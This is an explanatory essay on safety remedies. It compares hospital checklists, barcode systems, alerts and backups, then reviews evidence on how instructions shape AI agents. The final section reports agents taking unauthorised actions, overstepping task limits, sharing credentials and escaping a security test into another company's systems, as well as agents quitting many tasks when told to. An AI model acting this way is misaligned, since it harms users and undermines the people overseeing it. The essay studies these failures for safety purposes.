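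The surgical checklist belongs to the intermediate tier. The surgical team pauses at set points to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications fell from 11% to 7% after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Few safety measures have matched that, and health authorities around the world adopted the checklist.

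Ontario then required its hospitals to use the checklist, which allowed David Urbach and colleagues to test it on a much larger scale in 2014. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have had a modest benefit, but these results rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the first study.

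Defenders of the checklist replied that many Ontario teams had probably ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported almost universal use, but a completed form doesn't show whether anyone was listening. The removal of potassium from a ward is easier to verify, because a manager can look in the cupboard. If the defenders are right, the Ontario result supports the theory behind the hierarchy, since the benefit disappeared when it depended on thousands of people choosing to use the checklist properly.

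These cases don't show that strong actions work and weaker ones don't. Potassium removal addresses one rare and deadly mix-up, while the checklist is supposed to reduce every kind of surgical harm, which is much harder. Nobody has studied potassium removal as rigorously as Urbach studied the checklist, so any shortcomings are less likely to have been found.

Training has also had at least one impressive result. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 Veterans Affairs hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. The programme adapted crew resource management from the airlines, added briefings before and after operations, and followed up with a year of coaching. Surgical deaths fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others. The trained hospitals had started with somewhat higher death rates, so they may have had more room to improve, and the briefings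 changed how teams worked as well as what they knew. Still, a reviewer would have been wrong to dismiss the programme just because it was training.

The fairest comparison between a weaker and a stronger remedy involves an error much like deleting the wrong database. Doctors who order drugs or tests by computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. In a trial published in 2013, Jason Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians at a New York hospital system to different versions of the ordering software. One version displayed the patient's details and had the clinician click to confirm. Another required the clinician to type the patient's initials, sex and age before continuing. To find errors, the researchers searched the system's records for orders that a clinician cancelled within minutes and then placed for another patient.

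Requiring a click reduced the odds of an error by 16%, and requiring typing reduced them by 40%. Clinicians were randomly assigned to a version, so differences between them are an unlikely explanation. The trial counted errors that people caught quickly, so it measured near misses rather than injuries. Even the typing requirement, a forcing function, left more than half of the errors in place. Still, the trial is good evidence that, for slips of this kind, making people stop and produce the right answer prevents more errors than asking them to look.

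The effect of such a design may also last. In a 2015 study of five emergency departments, Robert Green and colleagues tested a confirmation screen that clinicians could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by about 30% at first and were still about 25% lower two years later. The study did not compare the screen with a reminder, whose effect might have faded faster.

### Two critiques of the hierarchy

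Wood and Wiegmann, in *Beyond the Corrective Action Hierarchy* (2020), accept that strong actions can prevent errors or soften their consequences. They object that the hierarchy focuses reviewers on the error rather than the conditions that produced it. Suppose a hospital buys feeding-tube connectors that will not fit an intravenous line. If the ward is short of staff and the purchasing department never consults nurses, the next accident will involve something else. They would judge an action by the level of the organisation it changes, so reforming how the hospital buys equipment could outrank a single well-designed connector.

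This scoring system applies Reason's preference for draining the swamp. It corrects a real oversight, since a review that only adds barriers will have to keep adding them. But changes high up in an organisation take years, and their effects are hard to trace. A new purchasing policy also depends on people continuing to follow it, which is the weakness the hierarchy was meant to expose. The hierarchy already ranks some organisational changes highest, such as tangible involvement by leaders, and the alternative ranking has no more outcome data behind it than the hierarchy does. A hospital that has just had a fatal misconnection should buy the connectors now and reform its purchasing as well.

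Liberati and colleagues go further and doubt that hospitals should rank remedies at all. They worked with a hierarchy from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, designed for industrial hazards such as chemicals and machinery. One objection is that its categories are crude. "Training" covers both a dull lecture and a realistic team simulation, which may have very different effects. The surgical programme at the Veterans Affairs hospitals supports this objection. A defender can answer that the action hierarchy already ranks simulation above ordinary training, and that reviewers could divide the categories further and still rank them.

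They also object that a ranking ignores whether the remedy fits the problem. If nurses miss the signs of sepsis because nobody has taught them what to look for, teaching will help and new equipment may not. This objection is right, and HSE's advice to match the remedy to the type of error implies the same thing. Reviewers can therefore discard remedies that do not address the cause first, and then use the hierarchy to choose the remaining remedy that depends least on memory and attention.

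Their last objection is that the hierarchy rates only the safety measure itself, although its success also depends partly on the support around it, such as committed managers and respected colleagues who vouch for it. But weak actions need this support at least as much as strong ones, and for longer. A hospital has to persuade people only once to accept a new connector, but it has to keep persuading them to follow a new procedure.

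They prefer a scheme by Charles Vincent and René Amalberti to a ranking. It describes five broad safety strategies and leaves the choice to local circumstances. Strict standards suit work that people can define precisely, while better monitoring and adaptation suit work that changes from hour to hour. The scheme allows for the variety of hospital work, but it gives little direction to a panel that is short of time and already inclined to recommend training. The study did not measure whether any of the 42 planned measures reduced harm, so it cannot show that the 35 at the bottom of the scale were more effective than their rank suggests.

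### A trial that would settle the question

Comparing how often incidents recurred after strong and weak remedies would mislead, because reviewers can find strong remedies for only some problems. A hospital can bolt a ventilator to the wall, but it has no equally definite fix for a missed diagnosis. If the missed diagnosis recurs and the ventilator accident doesn't, the reason may be the difference between the problems rather than between the remedies.

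Random assignment would solve this. After each incident, reviewers at many hospitals would write two plans for the same causes, one with only weaker actions, such as training, reminders and new policies, and one with at least one stronger action. A computer would then pick a plan at random. Both plans should demand similar effort from managers, so that the trial doesn't just measure how hard hospitals tried. Where it would be wrong to withhold a barrier, as with potassium, the computer could instead randomly choose which hospitals install it first.

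The researchers would need to count recurrences without relying on staff to report them, since a review can change people's willingness to report. They could find some errors in ordering records and laboratory results. For others, clinicians who did not know which plan a hospital had used could examine patients' notes. The researchers should also record how often staff performed the task, any new kinds of harm the remedy caused, and whether the hospital carried out its plan. They should keep counting for at least two years to find out whether advice loses its effect and whether people learn to work around barriers.

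Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of incidents recurred within two years under the weaker plans and 5% under the stronger ones, researchers would need about 435 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if incidents at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The Virginia system reviewed 57 events in about four years, so it would take about sixty years to supply enough incidents on its own. Hong Kong's public hospitals investigate enough serious events to do so in a little over eight years. For common slips, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient, a few months of computer records might be enough.

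## How guardrails fail and how designers respond

A guardrail protects people only if it keeps working and creates no serious dangers of its own. Critics doubt that guardrails meet these conditions, and they can point to barriers that staff bypass, alarms that nobody responds to and safety devices that have caused accidents. Most of these failures have known causes, and designers have found ways to reduce them, but most of those fixes require people to maintain the guardrail for as long as it is in use.

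### Barcodes on the doorframe

In many hospitals, a nurse scans the barcodes on a drug's packaging and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the doctor's order. If either doesn't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason.

For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workarounds, which the Dutch study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes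 on doorframes, carts and supply cupboards, or wore a set on a sleeve. They could then scan a code without going near the patient, and the computer would still record a proper check. When a dose came in several packets, some scanned one packet repeatedly and assumed that the others held the same drug.

The nurses mostly had practical reasons for working around the scanners. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and scanner batteries died. Some computer carts would not fit through the door of a patient's room, so the alert appeared on a screen in the corridor where the nurse could not see it. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered them. Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds. They also found nurses who trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the drug's name and dose.

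Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. In more than three quarters of the drug overrides, the only explanation was that the barcode would not scan. These rates do not measure how common workarounds were, because a nurse who scans a doorframe triggers no override, and overriding a torn barcode may do no harm. The study did not count injuries either. But in a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts (nearly four per 1,000 scans) apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, so the system was probably catching many errors despite its gaps.

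Koppel and colleagues concluded that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to equipment and hospital policies made several workarounds less common. Koppel's team expected new workarounds to appear as the technology and the patients changed, so someone would have to keep watching how nurses used the technology. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, also found that a poor fit between equipment and ward routine could easily undo the benefits.

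Separate credentials for a production database can fail in the same way. If engineers have to wait a day for the stronger login, they will be tempted to share one or stay logged in.

### Alerts that doctors learn to dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 of these warnings at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them. Research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* found override rates from 49% to 96% in different health systems, so the Medina rate is high but not exceptional.

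The same review describes a large teaching hospital where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, so a doctor who dismissed all 48 without reading them would have made only about four mistakes. Dismissing alerts becomes a habit because it is nearly always correct, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then overlook the few alerts that could prevent harm. Acceptance also falls by about 30% with each additional alert in a visit, according to research cited in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*. If that 30% compounds, doctors accept the fifth alert only about a quarter as often as the first.

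A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the two most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If those doctors did as they said, the warning worked in about 60% of the cases counted as overrides. However, a reason entered to clear a screen is weak evidence of what the doctor did next.

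Designers can respond by showing fewer alerts. The teaching hospital withdrew its system and rebuilt it with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. That would leave about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four important ones, a third of the alerts would be important, compared with one in twelve before.

Designers cannot be sure of removing only the useless alerts, so they have to accept some risk of missing a dangerous interaction if they want doctors to pay more attention to the alerts that remain. That risk is easiest to justify for interactions that do little harm. For the few that can kill, a hospital may do better to hold the order until a pharmacist has looked at it. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions one by one may fall into the same habit as the doctors.

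### Operators who only watch

Some engineers deal with human error by automating the whole task and keeping a person to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked how this affects the supervisor. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that a computer runs until something goes wrong and an operator has to take over.

Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer run a plant may become a beginner again. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. The operator has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also knows less about what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter or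 half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

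Bainbridge made a persuasive argument about how these accidents happen, but gave no figures for how often they did. Her argument applies best to machines that take over a task people used to practise. A login that cannot delete production data takes no skill away from the engineer who uses it, but automatic backups might erode skill, because after a few years a team may have nobody who has ever restored a database by hand.

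Her remedies depend on how quickly a fault develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a fault becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower faults, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

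She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can correct it. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The action hierarchy ranks ordinary training near the bottom, but a structural remedy can make training more necessary.

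### Backups that nobody had tried to restore

Safeguards can fail without obvious signs, as GitLab's backups did in 2017. The company had four ways of copying its data, and it explained in its review why each was missing, useless or inadequate on the night an engineer deleted the main database.

The daily backup program was the wrong version because it ran on a server with no database. GitLab's software matched the program's version to the database on the same server. With no database there, it defaulted to 9.2, while the live database used 9.6. The mail server rejected the error messages because they lacked a digital signature.

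Engineers could not use the standby database because they had already wiped it while trying to repair it. GitLab's cloud provider offered snapshots of whole disks, but staff had not turned them on for the database servers because they assumed that the other backups, which nobody had checked, were sufficient. Each safeguard was unavailable for its own reason, so this was not a common-cause failure, but having several safeguards made it easier to neglect one.

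The fourth method, a daily snapshot of the live database that GitLab loaded into a test environment, did work. By the time of the accident the latest automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old, but GitLab had a newer copy to restore from, only because an engineer had wanted fresher data for a test. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The snapshots probably kept working because staff also used them for testing. If they had stopped, somebody would have noticed that the test environment was out of date, whereas nobody needed the proper backups until there was an emergency.

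GitLab then began taking snapshots every hour, so that it should lose at most about an hour of data instead of a day's. It also planned to test restoring its backups automatically and to make someone responsible for the durability of its data, and it published the status of its backups on a public web page. When GitLab published its review ten days after the accident, anyone could see on that page that regular backups had stopped again. The latest was three days old because the company had paused backups while it rebuilt its standby servers.

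### Safety devices that cause accidents

The GitLab engineer was deleting data only because the standby database, itself a safeguard, needed repair. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose pessimism the Berkeley researchers set out to test, thought accidents of this general kind were unavoidable in some systems.

Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can interact in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads quickly from one part to another. In a system with both properties, a new safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest, so it may prevent one accident and make another possible. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

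*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a simpler case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Designers had put a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the safety equipment confused its operators. Perrow described the sequence in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. A relief valve failed, the reactor lost coolant, and emergency pumps injected more water. The pressure then fell in the core but rose in another part of the system, which operators had learned to fear overfilling. They turned the pumps down and made a serious accident worse. Perrow argued that nobody could have trained them for every such combination. He accepted that safety systems, backups and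 training help to prevent accidents, but he thought complexity would always cause some accidents that these measures could not prevent.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but think Perrow gave up too soon. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds parts. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that affect each other, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. Such changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to limit its consequences, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing why it might sink.

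This reply works well for the deleted database. Removing the everyday login's permission to delete production data gives the system fewer ways to fail. A program that inspects every command before it runs may still be worth having, but it adds its own bugs and settings, and a new administrator login that someone could misuse. When either option would prevent the same error, reviewers should usually remove the permission.

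Separation also has a drawback, as Perrow pointed out, because loosely connected organisations contain trouble well but pass on warnings badly. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned down their emergency pumps too early, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before it damaged the core. An engineer from the company that had built the reactors at both plants wrote a memo urging it to warn every plant with the same equipment. Colleagues passed the warning around the company for more than a year, and it reached the other plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

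### Forms that pile up after accidents

Incident reviews can also add safeguards that do nothing. In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues called this "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and other activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make work safer. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of the construction industry by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the three ways Rae thought clutter grows. Organisations duplicate a check they already have, extend a rule to people it was never meant for, or specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic task. Managers regularly add safety work after accidents, but little prompts them to remove it.

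In a 2020 talk, *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, David Provan, who worked with Rae on the idea, told a story about a mine where workers had to fill in a risk card before each job. Managers were pleased that everyone did. Provan and the managers tipped out a month's cards, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

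That is one consultant's anecdote, and some workers may have thought about the hazards without writing them down. But it shows the difference between counting completed cards and counting hazards found. Provan also claims that clutter makes organisations less safe. Raheemy and colleagues are more cautious and write that researchers need more evidence to establish a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

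Clutter is a problem for guardrails as well as for exhortation, because approval steps and confirmation boxes accumulate just as weaker remedies like forms do. Provan describes companies that required a permit for dangerous jobs, thought it worked, and extended it to every job. Workers became very quick at completing permits and stopped treating the fifth of their jobs that were dangerous any differently. Doctors come to dismiss alerts for much the same reason.

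Provan suggests asking what each safety activity contributes, how anyone knows it works, and whether the people it is supposed to protect agree. At one company, drivers had to submit a form with their route and planned breaks. It later installed live tracking in every vehicle but kept the form, until Provan asked why and staff decided they probably no longer needed it. People are reluctant to propose such cuts because they may appear not to care about safety.

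Cutting too much is also a risk. Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety specialists and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. They identified 11 types of clutter and separated activities that have little value in themselves from useful ones that are badly designed or carried out. Abolishing a useful check because its form is too long would remove some protection, so it is better to shorten the form.

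### What a good guardrail needs

These failures suggest five conditions for a good guardrail. The table applies them to separate credentials for a production database.

| Condition | What it would mean for the credentials | Work that never ends |
|---|---|---|
| The safe route is the easy one | Engineers can do all their routine work with the everyday login | Watching how engineers really work and removing delays |
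| It rarely blocks legitimate work | An engineer with a good reason gets the stronger login within minutes | Reading the refused requests and adjusting the rules |
| It fails visibly | An alarm sounds if the everyday login regains the power to delete | Answering the alarm and making sure it still works |
| Someone tests it on a schedule | Each month, a program uses the everyday login to try to delete a dummy table in production | Reading the result and repairing what failed |
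| It has an owner who can remove it | A named person decides whether the arrangement is still worth the trouble | Finding a new owner when that person leaves |

The last condition is the hardest to apply. If a barrier has stopped nothing for three years, its owner cannot easily tell whether it is useless or the rare event has not happened yet. A test shows whether the barrier works, but not whether anyone still needs it. Google's checks on its disk-erasing software proved useful only after three years. An owner should therefore consider how bad the accident would be as well as how long ago the barrier last stopped anything. The owner should be much slower to remove a lock on customers' data than a form about driving routes.

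Every row of the table describes a job that someone has to do carefully, so a guardrail moves the need for care from the people who use the system to the people who design and maintain it. This is usually a good exchange for the fifty engineers in the earlier example. They delete about 1,000 test databases in five months, and if they rely on a reminder, they have to be careful every time. If a maintainer tests the credentials monthly, the maintainer has to be careful five times over the same period, at a quiet moment, and a colleague can look up the result.

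But a maintainer's lapse leaves all fifty engineers without protection, and it may stay hidden much longer than a mistyped command. A company can automate the monthly test, but then someone has to notice if the test stops running. It can add an alarm for that, and Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where people must notice a rare event quickly. Eventually, though, a person has to care whether the last alarm works. The habits that defenders of vigilance recommend, such as treating a missing backup report as a sign of something worse, are most useful here.

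People who use the system still need some care and judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up Bainbridge's theme and argues that designers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of the usual remedies would work without it. The barcode scanners depended on this variation every day. When a patient urgently needed a drug and the barcode was torn, a nurse had to decide whether to give it anyway. Making overrides impossible would make the guardrail stricter, but some patients would wait for their medicine until someone found a readable label.

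## How far instructions and training make AI agents careful

Reminders do little to prevent a human slip, because the engineer who types in the wrong window already intends to leave production alone. Before running a command, an agent's model usually writes about what to do next, and its instructions help shape that text. Many harmful actions by agents therefore resemble what HSE calls mistakes and violations, in which a wrong intention precedes the action. HSE recommends training and explanation for those, which gives some reason to expect exhortation to work better on agents than on people. Experiments since 2025 suggest that it sometimes does, depending heavily on what the instruction says and which model receives it.

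### What agents do beyond the request

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users never authorised. They started from 44 documented cases and wrote an authorization contract for each, containing the user's instruction, the conditions for completing the task, and a list of actions the user hadn't permitted. In one case, a user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum, but not to post there from the user's account. In testing, an agent found the right fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply. The benchmark, AuthorizationBench, records that run as both complete and unauthorised.

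The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The simulated environment did not block the forbidden actions, because they wanted to see what agents do when nothing stops them.

Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for the Chinese model GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness. If lapses are independent, even an agent with the lowest rate has about a 67% chance of taking at least one unauthorised action in ten such tasks.

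Agents would probably overstep less often in ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one. They also left out any text that would reveal the limit. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents infer the limits of a request, which is harder than obeying a plain prohibition. It may also miss some overstepping, because it counts only the actions listed in each contract. A language model counted these actions, and a person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 97.

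More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents acted without authorisation, which was in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Raising the effort is the closest equivalent to telling a person to think before acting, and it seems to fail for a similar reason, since thinking longer does not reveal a limit that nobody stated. Higher stakes did not clearly help either. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be chance.

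Agents that consulted the user before finishing acted without authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. It is still only a correlation, because agents were not randomly assigned to ask. They may ask more often on tasks where a limit is easy to notice and where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a real user who gets twenty questions a day may start approving proposals out of habit, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts. Researchers could test the effect of asking by instructing a random half of the agents to do it.

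### Vague limits and missing facts

Users rarely spell out everything an agent should leave alone. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent comes across something useful that goes beyond its task. In one of its 648 tasks, a user asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share and, once four people have voted, the winning time. Three tool calls are enough, but the polling software's replies contain extra details, including a field recommending a calendar invitation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent invitations and saved a summary, then listed both among the things it had done, apparently treating them as part of the job. HSE would call this a mistake, and a clearer request might have prevented it.

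Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Weaker models overstepped less, partly because they got less done. One overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of them. The tasks seldom forced an agent to overstep, since on 86% of them at least one attempt succeeded without overstepping. However, the rates show how agents behave when tempted, because the researchers revised each task until trial agents overstepped in at least two of eight attempts, or else sent it to a human reviewer. When a person later checked 20 finished tasks, only 12 met all five quality standards.

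Cao and colleagues also tried a harness that makes the model plan the whole job before carrying it out. One model's rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but its completion rate also fell, from 93% to 24%. Much of the safety gain may therefore have come from the agent getting less done.

Across repeated attempts by the three models that overstepped most, tasks that went wrong at least once did so about 83% to 86% of the time on average. The lapses clustered in particular tasks, which fits Reason's observation that the same circumstances provoke similar errors. A company can therefore find many of its agent's recurring lapses by running each kind of task a few times on a test system.

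Even a clear rule fails if the agent doesn't know when it applies. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains three files with harmless names, but one is a staffing document restricted to managers and the personnel department, and nothing the agent can see marks it as restricted.

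The researchers gave five models 60 requests like this, each of which would break a company policy if the agent carried it out as asked. The models broke the policy in 95.3% of cases. When the researchers added a few lines to the system prompt stating the company's general rules, the figure fell to 40.7%, although the agents still could not see which files were restricted or which contacts had left. The rate fell to between 25% and 32% for four of the models, but was still 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

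The improvement may overstate how much more careful the agents became. The original prompt told them to be fast and proactive and not to "ask unnecessary questions", which probably inflated the starting rate. The researchers also ran 60 harmless requests but counted policy violations on them, not needless refusals, so an agent could have improved its score partly by declining more work of every kind. An agent told a rule but not which files it covers can only guess, refuse or ask. A check outside the model can do better if it has access to the company's records.

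A prompt can also be factually wrong. In incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models had been running security exercises on the understanding that they had no internet access, when they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. The company now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and may make the agent behave worse.

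### Pressure to finish, and rules that get lost

An agent with an impossible task can report that it cannot finish or look for another way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared credentials and methods. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part.

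That seems to conflict with AuthorizationBench, where extra reasoning made no difference overall. The results may differ because AuthorizationBench always left a permitted way to finish. Without one, an agent that keeps working has little left to try except forbidden ways. The nurses who stuck barcodes on doorframes were also trying to finish their work when the approved method failed. In both cases, much of the remedy is to make the approved method work. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise can be solved before they give it to a model.

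Long jobs create a different problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the context fills up, some harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary, which may omit a limit the user mentioned at the start. A limit stated in the system prompt is usually safer than one mentioned in conversation, because the harness can supply the system prompt again in full. Zhang and colleagues note that even without a summary, a large amount of ordinary material can cause an agent to lose track of an early detail that defines the limit, although the agent could go back and reread it.

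There is little evidence on how often this happens. AuthorizationBench stopped each run after 35 turns or about five minutes. One of its three harnesses did no summarising, yet the rates in all three were between 18.1% and 19.7%. A test of this problem would need jobs that last hours, with the same rule stated once in some runs and repeated regularly in others.

### Instructions that made a large difference

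Telling agents when to stop has produced some of the best results for exhortation. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which a user's harmless request left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give a delivery worker named Alice Smith access to a home, and the agent has to work out which Alice Smith the user means. Another language model simulated the bank, lock or medical record system, and a third scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

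Mentioning that the agent could quit raised the safety score by an average of 0.17. A stronger instruction told agents that they must quit if they could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researcher who wrote this instruction knew nothing about the test scenarios.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks the agent quit |
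|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, then 2.22 | 1.05, then 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, then 1.87 | 1.16, then 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, then 2.11 | 1.96, then 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85, then 1.14 | 1.06, then 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, then 0.41 | 0.78, then 0.81 | 0% |

The tiny average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading because it includes models that largely ignored the instruction. Among the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good trade-off. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful, but its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

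The scenarios were ambiguous and dangerous by design, so stopping was often the right choice. In routine work, the same instruction could make an agent quit many more safe tasks, because it can hardly ever rule out every bad consequence of an action like deleting a test database. Someone would need to measure how often this happens. The models tested are also older, and GPT-5, the strongest of them, gained less than most of the other commercial models because it started from a much higher safety score.

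OpenAI reports a far larger effect. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during the same security exercises. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the rate of these attacks to less than a hundredth of its original level. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, whereas the original prompt was short and generic.

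OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction came from the instructions. A different harness can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't block any actions. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authorisation in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, with the same tasks and business tools. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test the new prompt in the old harness and the old prompt in the new harness.

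OpenAI also gives no absolute rates, and the remaining risk depends on them. If the model originally attacked something in half of its runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.5%, and 1,000 independent runs would almost certainly include at least one attack. If the original rate was 1%, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 runs would be about 10%.

### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

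Instructions can also change how agents divide their work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent did all the work or a project manager divided it among eight coders.

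Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is careful alone will be careful in a team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

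The transcripts suggest diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams tested the whole program less often than agents working alone, less often discovered that it would miss patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker for the news recommender.

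Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to fix any file, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 points, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. The gain rose to 32 points when the project manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. This combination was more reliable on both tasks than the lead alone, whose effect varied from model to model.

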